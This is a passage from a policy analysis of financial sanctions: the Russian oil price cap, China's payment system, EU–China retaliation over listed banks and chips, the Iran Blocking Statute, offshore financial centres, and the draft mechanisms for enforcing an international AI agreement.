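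3. The trader who knew the price declared it to the others in the chain. Insurers, who rarely see a sales contract, could rely on a signed promise.

An Indian refinery could still legally pay $75. It simply could not use a British insurer or a Greek tanker for the shipment.

At first the price cap seemed to work, as Russian oil kept flowing and mostly sold for less than $60. The price was low partly because Europe had stopped buying the oil, so Russia had to offer discounts elsewhere. In the summer of 2023 the market price of Russia's main export grade rose above the cap, and the oil still flowed. Russia and its traders had bought hundreds of old tankers, insured them with Russian or little-known companies, and found that buyers in India and China would accept them. Some other sellers lied about the price.

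The insurers' near-monopoly therefore gave Britain and its allies control over their own firms' share of the trade, but only temporary influence over the rest. When oil prices fell below the cap in the spring of 2025, some Western tankers returned to the Russian trade, which suggests that at least these shipowners had been obeying the cap. The cap also cost Russia money, since old ships are expensive to buy and run, but most of that was a one-off expense. Coastal states are left with a fleet of poorly insured tankers.

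The coalition behind the price cap on Russian oil has weakened. In September 2025 the EU and Britain lowered the cap to $47.60 a barrel without the United States. They have also sanctioned more individual tankers, which makes a ship hard to use even if its owner has found another insurer. The EU proposed a complete ban on maritime services in its 20th package, but abandoned it. The ban would have ended the cap's reliance on traders' honesty, but it would not have stopped tankers that already operate without those services.

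Insurance was a promising way to apply pressure because almost every ship needs it. But losing insurance is easier to work around than losing a dollar account, because a buyer who really wants a cargo can accept a bad policy, while a bank has no inferior substitute for its dollar account.

### China's payment system and its capital controls

China opened its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, CIPS, in October 2015. It clears and settles payments in renminbi between banks in China and banks abroad. Direct participants, many of them Chinese banks or their foreign branches, hold accounts in the system. Indirect participants, which are far more numerous, send their payments through a direct one.

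CIPS, China's system for cross-border yuan payments, handled 180 trillion yuan in 2025 and had 1,683 direct and indirect participants by May of that year, according to *The Long March of the Renminbi*, by the consultancy Boundary Advisors. That volume is roughly $100 billion per working day. CHIPS, the main private clearing system for dollars in the United States, settles close to $2 trillion a day.

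China's CIPS settles payments, as CHIPS and T2 do, so it does a different job from SWIFT, though people often describe it as a substitute. It also has its own channel for messages. Many foreign banks that use CIPS still send their instructions over SWIFT, because they already use it for every other currency. The EU could therefore disrupt some renminbi payments by disconnecting a bank from SWIFT. But the bank could switch to CIPS messages fairly easily if its Chinese partners agreed, since Chinese institutions would handle the money throughout. This makes CIPS more useful for protecting against sanctions than for imposing them.

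China's capital controls, which limit moving money across its border, restrict international use of the renminbi more than any lack of technology does. A Chinese citizen may normally buy only $50,000 worth of foreign currency a year, and foreign investors reach Chinese markets through approved channels. Foreign companies that earn renminbi therefore have to consider whether they will be able to spend, invest or exchange them later, and most prefer dollars.

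As a result, the pool of renminbi abroad is small. Deposits in the main offshore markets reached a record of about 1.8 trillion yuan (some $270 billion) in early 2026, more than half of it in Hong Kong. China's central bank has also promised foreign central banks up to 4.5 trillion yuan through swap agreements, which let them borrow renminbi in exchange for their own currency. By the end of June they had drawn 132.8 billion yuan, about 3 percent, according to Ding. The agreements may reassure a government that expects to lose access to dollars, but few governments seem to need the money now.

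The renminbi's rise has also been uneven. Its share of payments over SWIFT peaked at 4.74 percent in July 2024 and has since dropped by more than a third.

Capital controls do help China enforce sanctions in one way, because Chinese banks already check the purpose of many cross-border payments, which gives the authorities the staff and records to stop a particular company's payments. If Beijing lifted the controls to make the renminbi more popular, foreigners would have more to lose from being cut off from it, but officials would see less of what those foreigners were doing. Chinese savers could also send their money abroad, which is probably the main reason the controls remain.

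### Stopping a payment between two foreign companies

Suppose a Brazilian manufacturer owes a Malaysian supplier the equivalent of $10 million. The manufacturer banks in São Paulo and the supplier in Kuala Lumpur, and neither government wants to stop the payment. The two companies can choose the currency.

If they choose dollars, the money moves between correspondent banks in the United States, and Washington can order those banks to stop it. If they choose euros, it normally moves between banks in the euro area, and an EU asset freeze or transaction ban would stop it. If they choose renminbi, it could go through Hong Kong, which handles about three quarters of the renminbi payments outside mainland China that SWIFT records. It could also go through the official renminbi clearing banks in Brazil and Malaysia, which Chinese state banks own. Beijing could stop the payment by instructing the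 parent bank.

| Currency | United States | EU | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar | Yes | Only if a bank in the EU takes part | Only if a bank in Britain takes part | Only if a Chinese bank takes part |
| Euro | Only if an American bank takes part, or by threatening the others | Yes | Only if a bank in Britain takes part | Only if a Chinese bank takes part |
| Renminbi | Mainly by threatening the banks | Only if a bank in the EU takes part | Only if a bank in Britain takes part | Yes |

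Britain could be sure of stopping the payment only if the companies used sterling, which they have little reason to do. But it has a better chance than the table suggests, because so many banks have a London branch and may use it without thinking.

The EU could also have the Brazilian bank disconnected from SWIFT, which would make the payment harder in every currency. But this would punish all the bank's other customers over a single debt, and 27 governments would have to agree. The threat is credible only against a bank that repeatedly helps a sanctions target.

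American secondary sanctions could deter both banks in a payment, even one in renminbi, because they almost certainly need dollars for their other business. The threat of an EU transaction ban would deter them less, unless they did much business in euros. A similar threat from China would work best on a bank that finances trade with China.

The companies could also avoid correspondent banks by opening accounts at the same bank, for example in Dubai. That bank could settle the debt in any of the three currencies by reducing one company's balance and raising the other's on its own books. No American, European or Chinese clearing system would handle the payment, and the authorities might not learn of it for years. They could then cut off the bank's correspondent accounts, but this would punish it only if it still wanted them.

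## What happens when the target retaliates?

When a government cuts off a foreign bank, the bank's government may retaliate. China did so in August 2025, after the EU barred Europeans from dealing with two Chinese banks. In 2026 the EU had to soften another sanction because its carmakers depended on the target for chips. From 2018 it tried, mostly without success, to protect European companies from American sanctions on Iran. These disputes test how well the EU can stick to a decision, or protect its firms, once doing so becomes expensive.

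### Two Chinese banks and two Lithuanian ones

On 18 July 2025 the EU adopted transaction bans against Heihe Rural Commercial Bank and Heilongjiang Suifenhe Rural Commercial Bank, two small lenders in Chinese cities near the Russian border. It was the first time the EU had sanctioned Chinese banks over Russia. Many small and medium-sized Russian companies had turned to Heihe after larger banks cut them off, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Key Chinese bank reportedly halts Russia payments after EU sanctions*. The EU accused both banks of providing crypto services to Russia, according to WorldECR's *China sanctions Lithuanian banks in retaliation for 18th Sanctions Package measures* (2025). The bans took effect on 9 August.

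China had lobbied hard against the listings. Babel, a Ukrainian news site citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi warned Kaja Kallas of a backlash "three or four times" at a meeting in early July. When the EU went ahead, the Commission promised to review the two listings after six months.

On 13 August China put two Lithuanian banks, UAB Urbo Bankas and AB Mano Bankas, on its countermeasure list. According to Bloomberg's *China Sanctions Two EU Banks, Hitting Back at Europe’s Moves* (2025), this bans anyone in China from all transactions and cooperation with them.

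This did little damage. Urbo Bankas (2026) reported that the ban had no material impact on it, because its customers had already been sending very little money to China. Lithuania was also an odd choice if China hoped to break the EU's sanctions. At the time, any member state could have ended the bans on the Chinese banks by refusing to renew the economic sanctions on Russia, but Lithuania, which borders Russia and strongly supports Ukraine, was among the least likely to do so. China may have picked it because relations had already collapsed in 2021, when Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese" and China stopped clearing Lithuanian goods through customs.

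The EU removed the Chinese banks from its list on 23 April 2026, and China removed the Lithuanian banks from its own the next day.

### Did the retaliation work?

The Chinese lawyers writing for CTILS present the case as a successful precedent, in which countermeasures led the EU to reassess its position. Xinhua's *China lifts countermeasures against two EU financial institutions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry lifted its measures because the EU had lifted its sanctions, but the ministry's official statement doesn't explain why the EU did so.

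The EU's reason, given in the preamble to *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026), was that five foreign financial firms had "taken measures to close loopholes and terminate the relevant illicit activities". An annex names them as the two Chinese banks and three banks in Tajikistan. In *Questions and Answers on the 20th package of sanctions against Russia*, the Commission credited talks with the governments concerned and said they had also made some proposed listings unnecessary. It did not mention the Lithuanian banks.

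The EU would hardly admit in a legal text that it had given in to pressure, so its explanation needs outside support. There is a fair amount:

- Heihe had reportedly stopped accepting payments from Russia by 1 September 2025, about three weeks after the EU's ban took effect.
- The three Tajik banks left the list on the same day for the same stated reason. The Caspian Post's *EU Removes Three Tajik Banks from Sanctions List After Policy Review* attributes this to closer contact between Tajik regulators and the EU. Tajikistan is not known to have retaliated, and its banks spent about five months under the ban, against more than eight for the Chinese ones.
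- The EU also delisted 11 ships whose owners had shown that they no longer carried sanctioned Russian oil.
- The timing fits the promised review. Six months from the listing ended in mid-January, and Interfax (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 10 February that the proposed package would remove the two Chinese banks. Hungary and Slovakia then held up the whole package until April.

The EU also did not become more cautious about China in general. The package that delisted the two banks also froze the assets of several Chinese companies. China imposed its new export controls on European firms the same day it delisted the Lithuanian banks.

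The EU's explanation fits the evidence better than the lawyers' does, so the case is a weak example of Chinese financial pressure. Some evidence still points to Chinese influence. The Commission promised its review after Wang's warnings, so the promise may have been a concession to Beijing or to nervous member states. The EU also published no details of what Suifenhe or the other banks had changed. The threat of retaliation may therefore have helped the two banks more than the retaliation did.

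More exchanges of this kind may follow. On 26 November 2026 the EU removed a Chinese company, Yusha Group, from its Russia-related export control list. China's Commerce Ministry welcomed the decision and said it was considering applications from European companies to be removed from China's export control list, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes EU's removal of Chinese firm from sanctions list* (2026). If the two sides start trading removals, a listed company may have less reason to change its behaviour, since its government might get it off the list anyway.

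### The chips that carmakers could not replace

Yangzhou Yangjie Electronic Technology, a Chinese semiconductor company, supplies the car and defence industries. On 23 April 2026, the EU included it in a sanctions package for supporting Russia's military and froze its assets, so European customers could no longer pay it for chips.

Carmakers requested the relief. Within a month they were warning of chaos in their supply chains, according to Nardelli's *EU seeks to exempt banned Chinese chips to shield carmakers*, which does not name the companies. *EU forced to exempt banned Chinese chipmaker*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that they expected to run out of chips within weeks and have to halt production.

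European carmakers had recently faced a similar problem in the dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia. DW, citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, reports that Nexperia supplies 49 percent of the electronic components used by Europe's car industry. Carmakers can replace such parts in principle, but setting up new supply chains is hard.

Earlier sanctions had made the problem worse. The Commission said carmakers had come to depend more on Yangjie after sanctions hit its Chinese competitors, according to Statement's *EU Proposes Temporary Sanctions Exemption for Chinese Chipmaker* (2026). Each time a government lists a supplier, buyers depend more on the remaining ones, which makes those harder to list.

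The Commission proposed an exception on 22 May, to avoid what its spokesperson called a "severe disruption" (Reuters' *European Commission proposes Russia sanctions reprieve for dealings with Chinese chips firm* (2026)). The Council adopted it on 15 June. As Mayer Brown's *EU Adopts “Mini” Sanctions Package Against Russia* explains, national competent authorities can now allow two kinds of dealing with Yangjie:

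- transactions needed to end contracts that companies signed before the listing, if they finish by 31 December 2026;
- purchases of critical components until 16 March 2027, while the buyers switch to other suppliers.

Companies that use the exception must diversify their supply chains, according to *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/1336* (2026), a summary by Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board.

All 27 governments had to agree to the exception, and they did so in 24 days, compared with eleven weeks for the package that listed Yangjie. Governments evidently agree more easily when a proposal protects European factories and none of them has a reason to block it.

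Nobody has reported that China threatened to withhold Yangjie's chips. It had no need to, because the EU's freeze had in effect cut off the supply to the EU's own carmakers. The EU could have avoided this by phasing in the freeze from the start, as it did in the same package with contracts for Russian use of liquefied gas terminals, which run until January 2027. The Council probably did not know how much carmakers relied on Yangjie.

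Yangjie remains on the EU's sanctions list, and the EU adopted the exception alongside measures that sanctioned more companies, including some from China and Hong Kong. The March 2027 deadline gives carmakers a reason to find other suppliers, so Yangjie could lose its European customers for good. But until then, a company that the EU accuses of helping Russia's military can still earn money in Europe. If carmakers have not replaced its chips by the deadline, they will surely ask for more time.

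### European companies leave Iran

The EU tried to protect its companies from American sanctions on Iran. Iran had limited its nuclear programme under a 2015 agreement in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American secondary sanctions. The EU wanted to preserve the agreement, which would be worth little to Iran if European companies stopped doing business there.

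The EU's main legal defence was its 1996 Blocking Statute, which it extended in August 2018 to cover the restored American sanctions. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with those sanctions and bars courts in the EU from enforcing foreign judgments based on them. A company that suffers a loss because of the American laws can sue whoever caused it. A company whose interests are affected must inform the Commission within 30 days, and can ask for permission to comply if disobeying would seriously damage its interests or the EU's.

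The French oil company Total shows why this was not enough. It had spent less than €40 million on a contract to develop part of Iran's giant South Pars gas field. American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing, and it had over $10 billion invested in the United States. Total left Iran. National law sets the penalties for breaking the Blocking Statute, and in Germany, for example, the maximum fine is €500,000. A company would readily risk a fine of that size to avoid losing its American business. It could also say it was leaving for ordinary commercial reasons, which the statute allows.

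SWIFT faced the same choice in November 2018. The US Treasury warned that SWIFT could face sanctions if it kept serving Iranian banks on the American list. SWIFT was subject to the Blocking Statute, but it suspended several Iranian banks within days. It cited the stability and integrity of the global financial system and did not mention American sanctions. The Commission called the decision regrettable, and no European authority is known to have penalised SWIFT for it.

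In 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks because EU law required it. In 2018 the United States obtained much the same result against the EU's wishes. SWIFT belongs to banks that need dollars, so Washington can put pressure on it without legal authority over it. The EU therefore cannot be sure of keeping a bank connected, even though it can order SWIFT to disconnect one.

### A payment channel used once

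France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX in January 2019 to allow trade with Iran without sending money across the Iranian border. Suppose a German company sold €1 million worth of medicine to an Iranian hospital, and an Italian company bought €1 million worth of pistachios from an Iranian farm. The payments would work as follows:

1. The Italian buyer pays €1 million to the German seller through INSTEX.
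2. In Iran, the hospital pays the farm the same amount in rials through a sister company.
3. INSTEX and its Iranian counterpart compare their records to check that the two sides balance.

INSTEX could work only if Europeans bought about as much from Iran as they sold to it. European refiners had stopped buying Iran's main export, oil, for fear of American sanctions, so there was little money in Europe to pay exporters. INSTEX also began with food, medicine and medical equipment, most of which the American sanctions allowed anyway. Large companies stayed away, and in May 2019 a senior US Treasury official warned the head of INSTEX that it might lose access to the American financial system.

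INSTEX completed only one transaction, an export of medical goods in March 2020. Its owners, by then ten European governments, decided to close it in early 2023 and blamed Iran for obstructing its work. Iran had been uncooperative, partly because it wanted Europe to buy oil. But what INSTEX lacked most was European companies that did not care about the American market, and Iran's full cooperation would not have changed that.

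### What the Court of Justice required

The most important ruling on the Blocking Statute came from a dispute between Telekom Deutschland and Bank Melli Iran, an Iranian state bank on the American sanctions list. In November 2018 Telekom Deutschland cancelled its telephone contracts with the bank's Hamburg branch without giving a reason. Telekom Deutschland's parent company, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States. The bank sued, and a German court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to apply the statute.

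The Court ruled in December 2021 that a company must not comply with the listed American laws even if no American authority has ordered it to. The company may cancel a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was complying with the American sanctions, it has to prove that it had another motive. If it fails to, a national court can annul the cancellation.

This made it harder for companies to use commercial reasons as an excuse for complying with American sanctions. But the Court also let a company argue that annulment would cause it disproportionate losses. The national court must weigh that argument and consider whether the company had asked the Commission for permission to comply, which Telekom Deutschland had not. American pressure works best on companies with a huge American business, and these companies can also make the best case that obeying the Blocking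 Statute would be disproportionate.

China's blocking order of May 2026 has run into a similar problem, since the refiner Hengli lost business despite it. A government can punish its companies for obeying foreign sanctions, but to get them to stop, it would have to threaten a bigger loss than they face for defying the sanctions, or compensate them for that loss.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

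The EU now has a law that lets it hit back at a foreign government instead of penalising its own companies. The Commission proposed the Anti-Coercion Instrument in December 2021, while China was blocking Lithuanian goods, and it took effect in December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular decision. The procedure has four main steps:

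1. The Commission examines the case, normally within four months.
2. The Council decides by qualified majority whether it amounts to coercion, normally within eight to ten weeks.
3. The Commission tries to persuade the foreign government to stop.
4. If that fails, the Commission can impose countermeasures after a committee of national officials has voted on them. No single government has a veto.

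The EU's possible countermeasures include tariffs, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on foreign investment, intellectual property rights, banking, insurance and access to its capital markets. The EU can aim them at a whole country or at companies linked to the country's government. They do not include asset freezes.

By early 2026 the EU had never used the instrument. That January, Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plans for Greenland. The threat fit the definition of coercion well, and President Macron of France called for the EU to use the instrument. Trump dropped the threat within days. The prospect of European countermeasures may have influenced him, but so may falling markets and talks within NATO.

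Its main advantage is the majority vote, which means a foreign government that has won over Hungary or Slovakia could not use them to stop the EU from responding. Its main weakness is that it is slow. The first two steps alone can take about six months, and carmakers that expected to run out of chips within weeks could not have waited that long.

The instrument would also have made only a limited difference in the earlier disputes. China's ban on the two Lithuanian banks arguably met the definition, but it did too little harm to justify a trade conflict. Nobody coerced the EU over Yangjie. In 2018 the EU could have threatened American banks' business in Europe in return for relief from the Iran sanctions. But a qualified majority for such a threat would have been hard to find, because European companies and governments borrow from those banks and use them to sell bonds, and the EU relied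 on the United States for its defence.

### Who bears the cost

The EU's size protected it less than one might expect, because each company decided according to its own finances. Total had to weigh its American business against its contract in Iran, and the size of the European economy did not affect that choice. For its size to matter, the EU would have had to compensate companies for their losses in America, which it never offered to do.

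A company's exposure depends heavily on how quickly it can replace what it loses. Urbo Bankas could do without China because it had hardly any business there. Carmakers needed Yangjie's chips, even though these make up a tiny part of the cost of a car. A retaliating government can therefore do more harm by withholding a cheap component than by shutting out a bank, and China has many such components.

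Because EU sanctions require unanimity, a retaliating government has a better chance of ending them at renewal than before it. Removing a name early requires all 27 member states to agree, so pressure on one of them achieves little, but a single veto can block a renewal. A government that wants to break an EU sanction would therefore do best to press one vulnerable member state shortly before the renewal date. The switch to 12-month renewals for the economic sanctions on Russia halves the number of opportunities to do this.

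Britain decides its own sanctions, so a target cannot end them by persuading another government to use a veto. Ministers can keep a sanction in place for as long as they are willing to accept the damage from retaliation. But Britain would face that retaliation alone, with a smaller market than the EU's to threaten in return. China's leaders do not need anyone's consent either, but even they seem to have been unwilling to risk their largest banks' access to dollars to protect Hengli.

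## Which other financial centres would have to take part?

EU and British sanctions do not bind a bank in Dubai or Hong Kong that has no link to Europe. A company that loses its accounts in Frankfurt and London can look for new ones in those cities, and if it expects to be listed, it can move its money in advance. It can also trade through an intermediary, which need not involve a European bank. The energy analyst Sergey Vakulenko explained in The Moscow Times' *What We Trade in the Shadows* (2024) how such trade works with Russian oil. A Russian company sells a cargo cheaply to a firm registered in, say, Fujairah in the Emirates, which sells it to an Indian or Chinese refinery for more. Part of the difference stays in an account in Hong Kong or the Emirates and later pays for goods that sanctions ban from export to Russia.

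The centres that matter most are Switzerland, Japan, Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. All five are outside the EU and Britain, and each decides for itself whose sanctions its banks must apply.

### How much money moves

Langenmayr, Tovmasyan and Vosseler (2025), in *Bypassing Sanctions*, looked for diverted money in quarterly figures on foreign bank deposits from 1996 to 2015. They compared changes in the tax haven deposits of countries whose citizens came under American or EU sanctions with changes in those of countries not under sanctions. The havens were Switzerland, Hong Kong, Macao, Chile, Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, so the results do not cover Singapore or the Emirates.

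| Who sanctioned individuals | Deposits in all the havens | Deposits in Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +20% | +26% |
| EU | +15% (not statistically significant) | +80% |
| Both together | −27% (not statistically significant) | −48% |

(These percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic coefficients. The paper reads the coefficients directly as percentages, which gives 59 instead of 80 percent for the EU and Switzerland.)

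The Swiss column suggests that targets of European sanctions moved their money to Switzerland unless the United States sanctioned them too. But the 80 percent figure is based on very few cases, because almost every country under EU sanctions of this kind was also under American ones. The data also leave out shares and bonds, which make up most offshore wealth, and cannot show whether the money was moved by the listed people or by nervous compatriots.

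By contrast, when the United States imposed sanctions on a whole economy, deposits in the havens fell by about 29 percent, perhaps because people took their money home.

Banks can shift business abroad too. Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch (2023), in *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses*, studied German banks' lending from 2002 to 2015. After Germany applied EU or UN sanctions to a country, banks in Germany cut their lending there by about 37 percent, but their foreign affiliates often lent more, mainly those in places that had not adopted the sanctions or were poor at enforcing them. Foreign subsidiaries, which often do not have to obey EU sanctions, increased their lending more than foreign branches, which do. A 2018 version of the paper covered eleven rounds of sanctions and found stronger effects when the EU acted without the UN.

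Russian money has been harder to follow since 2022. According to Brookings' *Where have the current account surpluses gone?*, Russia's net claims on other countries grew from about $500 billion in 2021 to over $850 billion at the end of 2023. Russian deposits shrank in the main advanced economies and grew modestly in other countries that publish figures. That growth explains only part of the increase in claims, and nobody has established where the rest is. Some of the money moved with ordinary emigrants. Euronews (2023) reported that Russians' deposits in foreign banks rose about 2.5 times between January and November 2022, to some $82 billion, as hundreds of thousands of people left the country.

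*Exorbitant Privilege and Economic Sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2025) uses records of individual import transactions to show that the share of Russian imports invoiced in renminbi also rose, by 33 percentage points over 2022 and 2023. Third countries' swap agreements with China seem to have contributed to the rise.

### Whose sanctions each centre applies

| Centre | Sanctions it applies | Main enforcing body |
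|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | The UN's, and the EU's when the government adopts them | State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) |
| Japan | The UN's and its own, which usually follow the G7's | Ministry of Finance |
| Singapore | The UN's and, rarely, its own | Monetary Authority of Singapore |
| Hong Kong | Only the UN's | Hong Kong Monetary Authority, for banks |
| United Arab Emirates | The UN's and its own terrorist list | Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation |

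Swiss law lets the government adopt other people's sanctions but not design its own, as a SECO official explained in Swissinfo's *Switzerland has frozen CHF7.5bn in assets under Russia sanctions*. On 28 February 2022 it adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia, according to SECO's *Ukraine* (2024). The frozen assets fell to 5.8 billion francs at the end of 2023 because securities lost value, then rose to 7.4 billion ($8.4 billion) a year later as Switzerland adopted more EU listings. Swissinfo's *Swiss Frozen Russian Asset Tally Jumps to $8.4 Billion* adds that another 7.45 billion belonged to Russia's central bank.

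Swiss bankers had estimated total Russian wealth in their banks at 150 to 200 billion francs, so the freeze on private assets covers perhaps a twentieth of it. This doesn't necessarily mean enforcement is lax, since most rich Russians are not on the sanctions list. Swiss practice does differ from the EU's in places. Russia's National Settlement Depository, which holds securities for investors, is under a freeze, but SECO's guidance of June 2026 exempts securities it holds that belong to others, as Chambers points out.

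Japan has no general sanctions act. It relies mainly on its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which lets the government require permission for transactions with listed parties and then refuse it. *Measures based on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (2024), a March notice from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the country's new asset freezes as "in line with the measures taken by other major countries". Japan also acts against banks in third countries. In January 2025 it froze the assets of a Georgian bank that had allegedly helped Russia evade sanctions, along with those of three Russian banks, Newsday reported. That September it listed another 51 organisations and 14 individuals, according to The Nation Thailand's *Japan expands sanctions against Russia over Ukraine invasion* (2025).

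Singapore seldom imposes sanctions without a UN decision, but it did so in March 2022. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Sanctions and Restrictions Against Russia in Response to its Invasion of Ukraine* (2022) barred all financial institutions in Singapore from dealing with four Russian banks: VTB, Vnesheconombank, Promsvyazbank and Bank Rossiya. Institutions that already did business with them had to freeze their assets. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore sanctions measures come into force*, the order also covers anything the four banks own or control, and allows companies that supply Russia with certain goods to be added. It does not name oligarchs, so a Russian whose accounts the EU has frozen could lawfully keep an account in Singapore if a bank there would accept the risk.

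Hong Kong says it has no legal authority to act on other governments' sanctions. In October 2022 a yacht connected to the steel magnate Alexey Mordashov, whom the EU, Britain and the United States had sanctioned, docked in the territory. The city's leader, John Lee, said Hong Kong would apply only UN sanctions, Taipei Times (2022) reported. Ukraine's foreign minister asked Lee in 2024 to stop Russia from using the city for evasion and received much the same answer, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong adheres to global sanctions, rule of law*.

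Hong Kong's banks are more cautious than its government. TASS's *Hong Kong banks not obliged to follow anti-Russian sanctions* quotes the monetary authority making the claim in its title, but also reports that the territory's largest bank had stopped Russian customers from buying securities. The bank presumably had more to lose in London and New York than it could earn from those customers.

The Emirates have a similar rule. Guidance issued in 2021 by the Emirati sanctions office, then called the Executive Office of the Committee for Goods Subject to Import and Export Control, defines "sanctions lists" as the UN's list and the country's own terrorist list. Russians took advantage of this. *Foreign investment in the Dubai housing market, 2020-2024* (Alstadsæter, Collin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that in the two years after the invasion Russians bought up to $2.4 billion of finished homes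 in Dubai and $3.9 billion of homes still under construction. The estimate combines public sales data with assumptions about the Russian share of purchases, checked against leaked ownership records. It does not account for homes that Russians sold, and most of the buyers were probably not on any list.

Emirati banks responded to American pressure even though Emirati law did not change. After the United States threatened secondary sanctions in December 2023, large Emirati banks began limiting payments and closing Russians' accounts, according to The Moscow Times' *UAE Banks Limit Payments With Russia Over Secondary Sanctions Threat* (2024).

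Each of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto UN sanctions, so a rule of applying only those sanctions would never require Hong Kong or the Emirates to act against Russia, China or the United States, or against a company that one of the three wanted to protect. Hong Kong is also part of China and implements UN sanctions on instructions from Beijing.

### What the G7 has managed to coordinate

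G7 members share intelligence and proposed names, but each adopts its own sanctions list under its own law, so a target can be on one list for months before it appears on another. In March 2022 the G7 set up a task force with the EU and Australia to trace the assets of Russia's elite. A year later the task force reported that its members had frozen more than $58 billion. A separate body, the Enforcement Coordination Mechanism, brings together senior officials to counter evasion of sanctions and export controls (US Department of Commerce's *G7 Enforcement Coordination Mechanism Deputies Meeting*).

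The biggest success was the joint freeze of Russia's reserves. The New Lines Institute (2025) estimates that $104.6 billion to $125.7 billion of the frozen state assets is deposited outside the EU, though Euroclear manages some of it. If Japan, Britain or the United States had stayed out, Russia could still have used part of that money and would have had a safe place to send more.

Coordination on which ships to sanction has also improved, at least between the EU and Britain. Their lists of tankers that carry Russian oil barely overlapped in 2024. By July 2026 the EU had listed 671 ships and Britain 621, according to *An update on Europe's Russia sanctions* (Brooks and Harris, 2026). Both lists included 573 of the same ships, and 178 of these were on the American list as well. But the United States has not listed any such tanker since President Biden left office, and Russian exports from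 the Baltic have continued. Brooks and Harris found that ships' activity fell much more after an American listing than after a European one, possibly because their customers fear secondary sanctions. This evidence concerns ships, but banks have at least as much reason to fear American sanctions.

American participation in the G7's work has declined too. The Moscow Times' *Europe Says U.S. Scaled Back Russian Sanctions Evasion Enforcement* (2025) reported that European officials complained in March 2025 that Washington had "gone quiet" in the group that enforces the oil price cap and was mostly unresponsive in another group, which deals with military parts. That month the United States also vetoed a task force on Russia's tankers (Kyiv Independent's *US vetoes G7 proposal to establish task force on Russia's 'shadow fleet'*). h.ua's *G7 заявила про подальшу військову підтримку України та посилення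 санкцій проти Росії* (2026) reported that the G7 foreign ministers again promised closer coordination against tankers, insurers, oil traders and intermediaries in November 2026. It is too early to know whether the United States will do more this time.

The larger gap is in membership. The EU runs a wider forum for sanctions officials, which Japan and Switzerland attended in October 2025, but the European Commission's *Statement on the sixth Sanctions Coordinators Forum* (2025) does not list Singapore, Hong Kong or the Emirates among the participants.

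### Whose absence would hurt most

The ranking below orders the five centres by how much each would weaken the sanctions if it alone stayed out, starting with the most damaging. It assumes that Europe and Britain sanction a target and that the United States neither helps nor interferes. The ranking is a judgement, since no study covers all five.

1. Switzerland. It is one of the world's largest stores of foreign wealth and is next door to the EU, and its banks can offer a target almost everything that banks in Frankfurt or London do. It also has the best evidence of diversion, thin as that is.
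2. Hong Kong. A target could hold dollars, euros or renminbi there and set up trading companies to buy what it needs. For a Chinese target Hong Kong would come first, because much of the target's foreign business would already go through it.
3. The United Arab Emirates. Its banks are smaller, but Russia's experience shows how useful its traders, property market and dirham accounts are to someone who has to leave Europe.
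4. Singapore. It is a bigger financial centre than Dubai, and one could argue for putting it third. But its large banks do a lot of business in Europe, so many would probably turn a listed customer away without an order from their own government.
5. Japan. Few foreign companies or oligarchs would think of moving their money to Tokyo. Japan would rank much higher if the target were a central bank, which might hold a good part of its reserves in yen.

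The order of the centres changes if one also considers which are likely to stay out. Japan and Switzerland joined the sanctions on Russia within days, and Singapore joined in part. Hong Kong and the Emirates did not, and would probably refuse again unless the UN Security Council acted. Europe would then have to pressure their banks directly. It can threaten them with transaction bans, as it has already done to a few firms in both places, but this will work only on banks that need euros.

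## Who could use finance against a violator of an AI agreement?

The United States and China have talked about limits on AI but published nothing that a bank or a court could apply. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they saw a need for "joint guardrails". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that both sides want a human involved in any major military action. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work. The two leaders also want different things. Euronews' *Trump rejects global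 AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned against regulation that could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control.

No AI agreement known to be in force between states provides for sanctions. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, the best-known binding text, relies on reports and consultations among its members. Stronger enforcement measures appear only in drafts.

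### What the drafts say about punishment

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent this. The agreement would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

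A suspected violation would go through these steps:

1. A member state raises its concern. The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days.
2. If that settles nothing, the Executive Council takes up the case. Its first members would be the United States and China. It can order an inspection by consensus, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours.
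3. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, "call for sanctions" or recommend "protective actions".
4. Protective actions include sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, members should first try other measures, such as economic sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans.

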